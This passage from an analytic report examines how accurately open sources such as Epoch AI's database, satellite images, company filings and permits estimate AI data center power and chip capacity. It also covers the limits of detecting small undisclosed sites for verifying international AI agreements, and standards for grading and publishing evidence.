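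The rental figure also has the largest absolute uncertainty. ChinaTalk estimated it from reports and tenders for overseas clusters, such as one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Malaysia, then added an allowance for undiscovered clusters. The estimate may already be out of date. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, described U.S. moves in November to block both smuggled chips and rentals abroad.

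Chinese production has grown. ChinaTalk counted about 650,000 Ascend 910Cs, while Cottier and Bye cite sales of 907,000 by the end of March 2026. The difference would add about 200,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with a combined capacity of 880,000 H100e. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed two million, which would equal nearly 1.2 million H100e with the same mix of chips.

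Comparisons with the United States vary even more. Tao cites a fivefold American lead in existing capacity, whereas the Institute for Progress estimated a lead of 21 to 49 times. The second estimate covers only chips made in 2026, so it leaves out everything China bought in earlier years. It also assumes that China gets no foreign chips, legally or illegally. The range depends on whether the estimate uses the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's Blackwell chips or their much higher 4-bit speed.

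## Where the kinds of evidence agree and disagree

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has more public evidence available than most AI data centers. Crusoe, a data center developer, built eight similar buildings there. Oracle owns the chips inside, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI found six sources that imply a total facility power of between 139 and 190 MW per building. After comparing them, it chose an estimate of 147 MW.

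### Six figures for one building

Epoch AI describes the six sources by type on its methodology page but doesn't list them. Some are direct reports of capacity, and others come from its cooling and chip models. The table shows six figures that can be worked out from public evidence about the site, though these may not match Epoch AI's six. Where a source gives IT power, the calculation assumes a peak PUE of 1.4.

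| Evidence | Calculation | Total power per building |
|---|---|---|
| Crusoe's figure for IT power | 103 MW × 1.4 | 144 MW |
| About 50,000 chips per building | 50,000 × 2.17 kW × 1.4 | 152 MW |
| Planned size of the campus | 1.2 GW ÷ 8 buildings | 150 MW |
| Two substations | (200 MW + 1 GW) ÷ 8 buildings | 150 MW |
| Gas turbines | 360 MW ÷ 2 buildings | 180 MW |
| Chillers in satellite images | Epoch AI's cooling model | Within 139–190 MW |

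Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) gives the IT power, chip count and substation ratings, and heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* gives the planned 1.2 GW. Cleanview found the turbines' capacity in permit documents. The turbine figure is the weakest because it depends on Crusoe having sized the turbines for the first two buildings alone and installed no spares.

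Most of these figures come from the same plan. Crusoe reported the IT power and the number of chips, and the companies behind the project gave the size of the campus. Researchers can confirm from overhead images that the turbines and substations exist, but the builders chose their ratings to suit the plan. If Crusoe had later installed half as many chips, all five figures would be wrong. Counting chillers in an image is the most independent method, although it also measures only what the builders were preparing for.

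In September 2026, an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, which is exactly six times Crusoe's figure of 103 MW. Two companies that had measured power separately would rarely agree so closely, so both were probably quoting the same design figure. Oracle's statement is therefore good evidence that the design hadn't changed, but weaker confirmation of Crusoe's figure than it seems.

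A standard formula shows how little dependent sources add. If *n* estimates are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is *r*, they are worth this many independent estimates:

**n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)**

If the errors in six sources have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, their average is only about as accurate as the average of 1.7 independent sources. For example, if each source is accurate to within a factor of 1.4, the average of six independent sources would be accurate to within a factor of about 1.15. With a correlation of 0.5, the factor would be 1.29, and if all six repeated one claim, it would be 1.4, the same as for a single source.

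Trackers can also agree because they share data. Globaia's *The Build-out* charts the growth of AI data centers using only Epoch AI's figures. The Federation of American Scientists' satellite study also draws on Epoch AI's database, which the study's author helped build.

Figures that aren't independent of each other can still reveal a misreading. heise online reported that the finished campus would have 400,000 GB200 boards, or 800,000 Blackwell chips. At 2.17 kW per chip and a peak PUE of 1.4, 800,000 chips would need 2.4 GW. The planned power was 1.2 GW, enough for 400,000 chips, so the 400,000 were almost certainly single chips rather than boards. This check works regardless of who supplied the figures, but it can't show whether the plan was honest.

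### Adding up the sites

Site estimates and chip sales are a more independent pair. Dividing one total by the other gives the database's coverage:

**coverage = computing capacity at known sites ÷ capacity of all deployed chips**

Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46% on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30–79%. The older catalog of announcements covered only 10–20%, according to Pilz and colleagues.

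The result depends on whether the world total includes delivered chips that are not yet running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* includes them. About 20 million H100 equivalents had been delivered by the end of 2025. If that total has grown 2.6-fold a year, it reached about 48 million by early December 2026. If chips start running a quarter after delivery, about 38 million of those were running by then.

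Epoch AI's 96 sites have 15.1 GW of IT power. At 1,000 H100e per megawatt, a value between New Carlisle's 790 and Abilene's 1,240, they would have about 15 million H100e, or 40% of the chips running and 31% of those delivered. Both results are within Epoch AI's interval.

Several things could explain the missing half. Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, but older chips can account for only a little of it. At the same growth rate, the world total at the end of 2023 was about 3 million H100e, less than a tenth of the chips now running. Data centers under 100 MW are a more likely explanation, because Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first and there are many smaller ones. The sales total also includes chips that owners have since retired.

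Errors in the site estimates may also explain part of the gap. If Epoch AI's site estimates were all 20% too low, its true coverage would be about 58%. Comparing the two totals can't reveal errors that affect both equally. Such errors are a concern because Epoch AI uses sales data to infer which chips many of the sites contain.

### How errors combine

A site's computing capacity is its IT power multiplied by its computing capacity per watt, so errors in the two multiply. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Suppose, for illustration, that computing capacity per watt is accurate to within a factor of 1.5 equally often. If the two errors are independent, the combined factor is:

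**exp √((ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.5)²) ≈ 1.7**

A site estimated at 100,000 H100e would then have between 59,000 and 170,000 about 80% of the time. This combined error factor of about 1.7 is less than 1.4 × 1.5 = 2.1 because two independent errors are unlikely to both be large in the same direction.

The errors are not always independent, because one missing fact can cause several of them. A researcher who doesn't know that Google owns a site might assume a peak PUE of 1.4 instead of 1.2, and Nvidia B200s instead of TPU v7s. If the estimate starts from total facility power, the wrong PUE makes the estimated IT power 14% too low, and the wrong chip makes the estimated computing capacity per watt 17% too low. Together, these errors make the site's estimated computing capacity 29% too low.

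When researchers add up many sites, independent errors partly cancel. The total for 50 equal sites, each uncertain by a factor of 1.7, would be uncertain by only about 8%. Errors shared across sites don't cancel. For example, Epoch AI uses the same 1.14 allowance for extra computing equipment at every site, so an error in it would affect the whole total. Shared errors are probably one reason the interval for coverage is so wide (30–79%).

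### What Epoch AI has had to revise

Epoch AI's public changelog gives some idea of which estimates are fragile. It had 404 entries by November 6, 2026, and separates construction progress from revisions to earlier estimates. The table shows four recent revisions.

| Site | Power | Computing capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Wuhu | 199 → 197 MW | 97,000 → 53,000 |
| Huawei Horinger | 184 → 170 MW | 89,000 → 81,000 |
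| QTS Cedar Rapids, projected | No change listed | 3.67 million → 2.25 million |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, projected | 843 → 824 MW | No change listed |

Epoch AI cut its estimate of computing capacity at Wuhu, in eastern China, by 45% but barely changed its estimate of power, so the error was in the types of chip it had assumed. It had listed about 101,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C. It now lists more chips in total, but only 23,000 are 910Cs. The rest are 33,000 older 910Bs, 33,000 Ascend 950PRs and 84,000 of Nvidia's weaker H20s.

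On November 1, Epoch AI raised its estimate for Wuhu from 76,000 to 97,000 H100e, which put it ahead of Horinger. Five days later, the estimate for Wuhu was a third lower than the one for Horinger. If the latest estimates are right, an analyst who downloaded the database between those dates would have ranked the two Huawei sites in the wrong order.

The change at Cedar Rapids, in Iowa, was much larger. On October 30, Epoch AI named Meta as the site's "speculative" chip owner and user, cut the projected number of Nvidia's upcoming Rubin chips from 325,000 to 197,000, and added 202,000 B300s. The revision lowered the site's projected capacity by 1.4 million H100e, more than Colossus 2's entire capacity that summer. A projection that can change this much with a guess about the tenant is not a good basis for forecasting who will lead in 2027 or 2028.

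Power estimates have been steadier, as they were at Lake Mariner. The largest power revision in the table is 8%.

Counting revisions in the changelog would be a poor way to measure accuracy. The changelog includes only major changes, and it omits errors in estimates that nobody has rechecked. It also lists Abilene's rise from 421 to 618 MW on October 28 as a revision, although most of the increase came from two buildings that had opened since the earlier figure.

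### Which site reached a gigawatt first?

Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis have differed on which data center would be the first to reach a gigawatt. In September 2025, a headline by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis called Colossus 2 the "First Gigawatt Datacenter In The World", though the site then had about 200 MW of cooling and the description referred to its expected size. Epoch AI expected Amazon's New Carlisle site to reach a gigawatt first. Around the start of 2026, SemiAnalysis ranked New Carlisle fourth in the world and Google's clusters near Omaha and Columbus, Ohio, as the two largest, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026).

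Different definitions explain much of the disagreement. SemiAnalysis combined campuses linked by high-speed networks and counted ordinary cloud computing as well as AI. It estimated that Google's Columbus sites had more than 1 GW of computing capacity, about 500 MW of it for AI. Epoch AI counts only AI chips and treats Google's Columbus and New Albany sites as separate data centers.

Combining campuses does not seem to be the main reason. In early 2026, Epoch AI's estimates for Google's Columbus and New Albany sites added up to about 350,000 H100e, still less than New Carlisle's 470,000. Including ordinary cloud computing makes more of a difference. New Carlisle's 470,000 H100e would need roughly 620 MW of IT power, more than the AI part of Google's Columbus cluster but less than the whole cluster.

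The date a data center reaches one gigawatt also depends on whether you count IT power or total facility power. Data Center Richness described Epoch AI's gigawatt threshold as IT power, but Epoch AI uses total facility power. Its records imply that New Carlisle had about 910 MW of IT power on March 23, 2026, or 1.09 GW in total at a peak PUE of 1.2. The site did not reach 1 GW of IT power until October 19. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026) also dates New Carlisle's first gigawatt to March, based on its own analysis of satellite images.

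Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle reached 1 GW of both total power and IT power before Colossus 2. Colossus 2 passed 1 GW of total power between April and June 2026, and was still below 1 GW of IT power when New Carlisle reached that level in October. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW of IT power, which now makes it the larger site. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, companies have not reported power consistently across the Stargate sites, so Abilene can be listed as 1.2 GW or 824 MW even when sources agree about what is there.

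### Tests against stock-market filings

Company filings test an estimate better than another tracker's opinion does, provided that the estimate came first. SemiAnalysis published its chiller count at Colossus 2 eight months before SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and the count came close to SpaceX's figure. The filing can't test Epoch AI's newer estimates for the site because they use SpaceX's own numbers.

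Company-wide totals match less well. The table compares SpaceX's reported computing power with Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, converted from IT power to server power. The September figure comes from EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026).

| Date | SpaceX's total | Epoch AI's two sites | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 400 MW | 244 MW | 39% |
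| March 31, 2026 | About 1,000 MW | About 730 MW | 27% |
| September 30, 2026 | 1,700 MW | About 1,130 MW | 34% |

Epoch AI's total is lower every time. Random errors in counting equipment should sometimes make it higher, so the two totals probably cover different things. SpaceX's total may include idle chips or other sites. Including Epoch AI's later increase for Colossus 2 would reduce the September shortfall to 18%, which suggests that part of the gap came from a delay in counting new chips.

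Anthropic's filing is much less useful for this purpose. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports commitments and expenses in dollars, including $5.6 billion for computing in the second quarter of 2026. Converting that into chips requires a rental price. At an illustrative $2 per H100e per hour, $5.6 billion would pay for about 1.3 million H100e running all quarter, and at $1 for about 2.6 million. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025, so the spending could mean that capacity had hardly grown or that it had more than doubled.

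Researchers also can't assign the spending to particular buildings, because Anthropic rents nearly everything. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Epoch AI already uses filings like this to estimate which developers use which chips, so researchers need another source to test those estimates.

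### Forecast and actual opening dates

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when five American sites would pass 1 GW of total facility power. Its later records show how the forecasts turned out.

| Site | Forecast | Later record | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | About 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | April–June 2026 | 1–4 months |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | Not reached by early December | At least 8 months |
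| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | Not reached by early December | At least 6 months |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 (estimated) | 3–4 months |

Fairwater Atlanta has 636 MW of IT power and Prometheus 676 MW, so even at a peak PUE of 1.4, both would be below a gigawatt of total power. All five forecasts were too early, which suggests that Epoch AI's forecasts were biased toward early dates, though the sample is small. Some of the apparent delay may come from later changes to Epoch AI's power estimates rather than slow construction.

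Forecasts made only a few weeks ahead were not always more accurate. In a table from about the start of June 2026, Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to reach 820,000 H100e on June 21, but it did not record that capacity until October 19. Colossus 2 reached its forecast capacity two weeks early.

The "actual" dates are often estimates too. Epoch AI estimated that Abilene's last two buildings opened on November 1 by comparing them with an earlier one. In March, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had the previous September. Building 3 had taken about seven more months to open, so Epoch AI added seven months to the March date. It has no direct evidence of the opening, since Oracle gave no date for these two buildings in September and the latest satellite image in the record is from July.

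Trackers also disagree about when Abilene's third and fourth buildings opened. The permits gave a completion date of March 2026. Oracle said on April 22 that 200 MW was operational, which is enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI allowed another month for the third and fourth and dated them to May 23, but Cleanview, citing a Crusoe press release, reported that they still weren't online in June. Epoch AI's date was probably a little early. Oracle said on September 10 that it had delivered the next pair, but Epoch AI didn't add them to its changelog until October 28.

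Satellite images can still give useful warning of a long delay. Oracle's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, was due for delivery in the second half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays* (2026) describes images from early April that showed six cleared plots, with work started on only one. SynMax, the firm that analyzed the images, thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. Epoch AI forecast January 1, 2027, for the first chips there. The two trackers reached similar conclusions, but both relied on images of the same unfinished site.

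*How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?*, also from SynMax, is the closest thing to a systematic test. It compares SynMax's satellite observations with reported opening dates for 168 projects totaling 11 GW. SynMax sells these forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The test covers only dates, and the projects average about 65 MW, much smaller than the sites in the table above. No one appears to have published a similar test of power or chip estimates across many sites. Researchers have instead checked those estimates one at a time, when a company disclosed a figure.

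## What open sources miss: small and undisclosed sites

All the accuracy tests so far involve data centers that researchers had already found. These tests help in estimating the size of known sites, but not in detecting unknown ones. Epoch AI's power estimates have been fairly accurate where it could check them, yet its database covers only about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. Counting fans more accurately would improve the power estimates but would not reveal more sites.

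Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first and learns of most of them from announcements, news stories and other databases, so the known sites are not a random sample. A method that works well on them may do worse on a 15 MW hall in a country that publishes no permits. Researchers cannot measure how much worse, because they have no ground truth for undiscovered sites.

### When "none found" is evidence

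A search that finds nothing is evidence only if it would probably have found a site that was there. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a probability *p* that a region contains an undisclosed site, and the search had a probability *d* of finding it. If the search finds nothing, the remaining probability is:

**p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)**

If *p* is 30% and the method recognizes 90% of such sites in the area searched, searching the whole region and finding nothing lowers the probability to 4%. If the analyst searches only a fifth of the region, *d* is 18%, and finding nothing lowers the probability only to 26%.

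To estimate *d*, a researcher needs to know which areas the search covered, the dates of the images or records, and the smallest site the method can recognize, and needs to test the method on known sites of that size. Images taken before construction started can't rule out a data center, and neither can the absence of a generator permit in a place where small generators don't need one.

How strongly a site's absence from Epoch AI's database suggests that it doesn't exist depends on its size and location. Absence is fairly good evidence against a 500 MW AI campus in Ohio, but almost no evidence against a 20 MW site anywhere, since Epoch AI warns that it misses many data centers under 100 MW. A search that relies on one kind of source can miss even very large sites. Pilz and colleagues, for example, apparently missed Google's Nebraska site when they searched for announcements.

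A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence against there being several undisclosed sites than against there being one. If a search has a 50% chance of finding each site, it has a 50% chance of missing a single site but only a 3% chance of missing all five if there are five. This assumes that the misses are independent, but sites with the same design can all be missed for the same reason. For example, a search for cooling fans would miss any number of Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside.

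### How many data centers there are, by size

The task grows quickly as the sites get smaller. Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*, estimated how many data centers of all kinds exist worldwide, by total facility power:

| Total facility power | Best estimate | 70% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Above 100 MW | 140 | 110–225 |
| 10–100 MW | About 400 | 225–1,100 |
| All above 10 MW | About 500 | 335–1,325 |
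| All above 0.1 MW | None given | 10,000–30,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 10 MW to 0.1 MW therefore adds thousands of sites, and multiplies the total by somewhere between 8 and 90.

For the largest sites, Pilz and Heim added up the numbers that big technology companies reported, then checked the total against the electricity that all data centers use. The 70% interval for sites above 10 MW is the sum of the two rows above it, so it is probably a little too wide.

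The count of small sites is much less reliable. Companies that rent out data center space advertise it, but companies that run their own small server rooms have no reason to. Pilz and Heim compared their range with two directories of rented facilities, one listing about 2,200 and the other more than 8,500. If these make up 40% of all data centers, the totals would be 5,500 and 21,250. But their evidence for a share of about 40% concerns hardware, not buildings, and most company-owned data centers are about a tenth the size of rented ones, so the true number of small sites could be well above both totals. Pilz and Heim expected to have missed many small company sites and many in China.

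These counts are also more than three years old, and the number of sites above 100 MW has certainly grown. Most of the data centers they cover contain few AI chips or none, so the counts are best read as the number of places a searcher would have to rule out.

### What disappears as sites get smaller

Koopmanschap and Barten worked through how detectable a site is at different sizes, assuming that nobody is trying to hide it:

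| Computing capacity | Approximate power | Cooling equipment outside | Others with a similar steady load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses |
| 100 H100e | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-size businesses |

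By Epoch AI's factors, 10,000 H100s need about 13.9 MW of IT power, but newer B200s with the same total computing capacity need only about 8.6 MW.

A 10 MW data center still has unusual cooling equipment for the size of its building. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5–10 MW, so a 1 MW site is more likely to use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and hotels. A search that flagged every building with central chillers would return 3% of American commercial buildings. A 100 kW site needs only packaged air conditioners, which 43% of commercial buildings have.

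Electricity records are not much more distinctive, because even a steady 10 MW load could belong to many kinds of industry, including cryptocurrency mining. The U.S. Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with an average capacity of about 75 MW.

Small sites also leave less public evidence because they have fewer employees, attract fewer reporters and may need only one backup generator. The European Union requires reports only from data centers with at least 500 kW of IT power, enough for about 360 H100s.

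Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100e are "still mostly detectable" and that detection gets much harder below that. They acknowledge that this threshold rests on a single analysis, Joshua Clymer's small test of an image classifier. More effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may already be able to find them.

More efficient chips also make a given amount of computing capacity harder to find. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, capacity that needs 10 MW today would need about 4 MW in two years. A search that could find only sites above 10 MW would by then miss sites with up to 25,000 H100e.

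### A base-rate example

Even an accurate test produces mostly false leads when real sites are rare. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a country has 100,000 industrial buildings and 50 of them are undisclosed AI data centers. A visual test recognizes 90% of the data centers and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings:

50 × 90% = 45 real sites

99,950 × 1% ≈ 1,000 false leads

Only about 4% of the flagged buildings are data centers, although the test is right about 99% of buildings.

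A second check can shorten the list. If electricity records confirm 80% of the real sites and wrongly confirm 5% of the false leads, 36 real sites and 50 false ones remain, few enough to visit. But the two checks together miss 14 of the 50 data centers. The calculation also assumes that the two checks' errors are unrelated, but a cold-storage warehouse could pass both because it has chillers outside and uses power day and night.

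A real search for oil facilities had the same problem. In *OGNet*, Sheng, Irvin and colleagues (2020) trained a program to recognize oil refineries in aerial photographs. On a test set of nine refineries and 697 other places, it found all nine and raised three false alarms, for an accuracy of 99.6%. They then ran it on the continental United States, divided into 5.08 million squares.

The program flagged 1,902 places, after the researchers had merged neighboring squares and excluded two regions with many false alarms. People checked them by hand and found 114 refineries and 336 petroleum terminals. The other 1,452, about three quarters, were false alarms, many of them grain elevators, water treatment works and chemical plants. Most flags were wrong even though the program raised false alarms far less often than in the test, where the researchers had deliberately included lookalikes.

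The program also missed more than the test had suggested. It found 108 of the 147 refineries in four public databases, or 73%. Nearly half of the misses were due to wrong locations in the databases, so its true success rate was probably around 85%. It found only 24% of the petroleum terminals, which it had not been trained to recognize. A program trained on the giant campuses of American cloud companies could have similar trouble finding smaller or foreign data centers.

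Still, the search was useful for finding new sites. It cut 5 million squares to a list that people could check, and found 148 facilities that were in none of the four databases or the training data. But it would have been poor proof that no others existed.

### What proposed AI agreements expect of public evidence

These limits matter most for international agreements to restrict AI development, which several groups of researchers have proposed. Each government would want to know that the others had no undeclared data centers. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into checking that a country's declarations are true and checking that they are complete. They focus on computing that uses thousands of AI chips for several months.

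Baker and colleagues give satellite images and open-source information only a supporting role, mainly to choose suspicious sites for inspectors to visit. They rely on six main kinds of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that monitor data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They argue that a country planning a violation would choose the part of the system where it was least likely to be caught. Even excellent monitoring of declared sites would therefore be of little use if undeclared sites were easy to miss.

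In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart also doubt that a search for secret data centers could be the "load-bearing part" of an agreement, though they think it may work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold is a fifth of that, but they assume that nobody is hiding anything, while Scher and Thiergart assume that a well-funded government is hiding its data centers.

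Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking AI chips to tracking data centers, for three reasons. First, small sites can matter because developers can train one model across several data centers, as Google has done. A site with 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Second, tracking data centers would include many that have no AI chips, some of which run governments' classified networks. Third, fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, and watching them would be far easier than watching thousands of data centers.

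The Federation of American Scientists is more positive about satellite images, but it too recommends using them alongside other verification methods. It points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has a team that analyzes satellite images to check on nuclear facilities.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, six of which include satellite surveillance. Those six also call for a registry of chip locations and on-site inspectors. One of the eight would monitor any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s need about 20 kilowatts, roughly 1/500 of the power needed by the smallest site that satellite searches reliably find, so monitoring at that threshold could not rely on satellite images.

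The proposals combine these measures because each provides something the others lack. A declaration gives inspectors a list, and checking a list is much easier than searching a country. If a site has declared 50,000 chips and 2% are missing, inspectors who try to locate 150 randomly chosen chips have a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing. This kind of sampling cannot reveal a site that is not on the list. Images and public records can produce leads, but an inspector has to go inside a building to see whether it contains AI chips.

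Chip tracking gives a total to compare with the declarations. Koopmanschap and Barten tried a rough version of this with Epoch AI's sales data, which assigned 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100e to named companies. They thought investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million H100e unaccounted for, and treated that as an approximate limit on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100e would be enough for 100 sites of 10,000 each. The limit holds only if the named companies have declared all their own sites, because the sales data cover who bought the chips but not where they are.

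Tracking new chips would make searches less important over time. If an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory, and world computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, tracked chips would make up about 62% of the total after one year and 85% after two. To account for the older chips, inspectors would still depend on owners' declarations, sales records and searches.

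## Standards for sourcing, grading and publishing

Researchers can rarely check their estimates against a company's own figures, so readers have to judge an estimate partly by how researchers gathered, graded and reported the evidence. Three standards from other fields can help. The Berkeley Protocol explains how to save online material, NATO has a scheme for grading reports, and a US intelligence directive sets rules for stating uncertainty. None of them was written for data centers, and parts of each are poorly suited to this work.

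### The Berkeley Protocol

The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020) is a guide to investigating human rights violations and international crimes using online sources. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) published it with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. Many of its rules exist because web pages change or disappear, and a court may ask whether a saved copy is genuine.

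Before searching, investigators write down their question and separate what they know from what they assume. As they search, they record their search terms, search engines and the path to each useful item. When they save a web page, they should keep at least its address, its source code and a dated image of the full page. OHCHR also recommends recording who saved it and calculating a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. Investigators keep the original untouched, work on a copy, and log everyone who handles the file.

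A hash can show that nobody has changed a permit since a researcher saved it, but not that the company built what the permit describes. For most data center research, a dated copy of each source is enough. The full procedure is worth the effort when the evidence may end up in court, as it could in a dispute over unpermitted turbines.

OHCHR doesn't ask investigators to record every search result, which it considers too much work for too little benefit. That is sensible in a criminal case, but researchers who want to estimate how many data centers they have missed also need to record the searches that found nothing.

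### NATO's grades for sources and information

NATO's scheme, often called the Admiralty code, gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its information:

| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
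| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

Analysts grade sources and claims separately because a reliable source can pass on a false claim. An analyst could give Mississippi's permit for 41 turbines in Southaven an A as a source and still doubt that it described the equipment on site. A claim can earn a 1 only if an independent source confirms it, so reports that trace back to the same source don't count as confirmation.

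A single letter grade can be too crude for a company. Khazna was right that it had broken ground in Ajman, but its later claim about the steelwork looks wrong. Grading a company separately on its plans, its progress and its opening dates makes more sense. Another problem is that the scheme grades reports, while many data center figures are calculations. For example, an estimate of power from a count of chillers depends on the image, the count and the cooling model, and one pair of grades can't describe all three.

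### ICD 203: likelihood and confidence

The US directive, known as ICD 203, came out of American intelligence agencies' flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. The estimate used confidence language without explaining it, according to the US National Intelligence University. In 2004, Congress ordered reviews of how well analysts express uncertainty, and the first version of the directive followed in 2007.

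The current text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It gives each expression of likelihood a range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen, while confidence depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. An analyst might write that Meta probably owns the chips at a site, then say in a separate sentence that confidence is low because the only evidence is one anonymous source.

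ODNI also requires analysts to separate information from assumptions and judgments, and to explain what follows if an important assumption is wrong. They should consider other explanations, say what new evidence would change their view, and tell readers when a judgment has changed and why.

These likelihood terms suit yes-or-no questions, such as whether a building is running. A numerical interval is more useful for a quantity such as IT power.

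### How current practice compares

Epoch AI already follows many of these rules. It links to its sources, shows its calculations and lets anyone download the database. Its *Frontier Data Centers* (2025) allows free reuse with credit, and the suggested citation includes the date of access. Readers need that date because an estimate can change a lot within days, as the one for Huawei's Wuhu site did.

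Epoch AI's labels for owners and users, "confident", "likely" and "speculative", are useful but less precise than ODNI's system, because a single label can't separate the chance that a name is right from the quality of the evidence for it. "Likely" also doesn't necessarily mean a 55–80% chance, as it does in ICD 203. A name without a label can be doubtful too. On October 30, 2026, Epoch AI changed the chip owner at a site in Bayin Ulanqab, China, from "VNET", with no label, to "ByteDance (speculative)".

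Uncertainty intervals are less common than they should be. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval for its coverage of the world's computing capacity and provides a notebook showing the calculation. But its changelog gives single figures for each site, and readers have to look in a footnote to its methodology to learn that a power estimate might be off by a factor of 1.4.

The changelog also doesn't always give the reason for a change. Its entry for Wuhu lists the new mix of chips but not the evidence for it, which ODNI would expect an analyst to explain. Epoch AI explains some of its mistakes elsewhere, including its error about the cooling equipment at Fairwater.

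Second checks by colleagues, like those on the older catalog of AI supercomputers, catch typing errors and misread sources, but colleagues may share the first researcher's assumptions. Publishing the data lets outsiders check it too.

Outsiders can't do this with most paid databases. A closed method can still produce good results, and a few successes like SemiAnalysis's chiller count at Colossus 2 could earn the firm a B for source reliability on NATO's scale. But those successes would not confirm its figure for another site, which outsiders would still have to treat as a single report they can't check.

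### What two audits found

Many estimates of data center energy use depend on sources that readers can't see. In *Sources of data center energy estimates* (2022), Mytton and Ashtine examined 258 estimates from 46 publications. They traced 676 links, each connecting a publication to a source for one part of its calculation, such as servers or storage.

Only 31% of the sources Mytton and Ashtine examined were peer-reviewed, and 38% were reports that had not been. A reader could not easily check about a fifth of the sources, because 11% had broken web links and 10% had citations too vague to locate. Some of the documents behind the broken links may still exist, since Mytton and Ashtine deliberately did not look for other copies. The networking company Cisco had redirected many old links to its latest data, so the links worked but the original figures were gone.

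They also found that apparently separate studies shared data. The market research firm IDC was a source for 43% of the publications, mostly for numbers of servers and other equipment. A 2018 study by Malmodin and Lundén used IDC's data directly. It also cited a 2016 study by Shehabi and colleagues, which used IDC's data and cited a 2014 study that did the same. A reader could easily mistake these for three independent estimates, but an error in IDC's data could affect all of them.

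An assumption can also spread from one report to the next. In 2013, Corcoran and Andrae assumed that energy use would rise with network traffic. Andrae and Edler modified those scenarios in 2015, and The Shift Project, a French think tank, used their work in a 2019 report that many news outlets cited. Later research found that energy use did not rise in step with traffic. Reusing assumptions like this one helps explain why forecasts differ so much. IEA 4E's *Data Centre Energy Use* found projections for 2030 ranging from just over 200 terawatt-hours to nearly 8,000.

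Mytton and Ashtine traced each citation chain back only one step, so they probably missed some shared sources. Epoch AI's free data could become another shared source, and an error in its chip sales figures would then spread to all the work that builds on them.

In a newer audit, *Estimating data center water use*, Masanet (2026) scored 31 water-use studies and found no clear improvement across the board over time. About 36% of the studies neither calculated nor discussed uncertainty, and more than half gave no reason for the electricity demand they assumed. Estimates for 2030 differed 24-fold depending on whether each input was set to the highest or lowest value from American studies.

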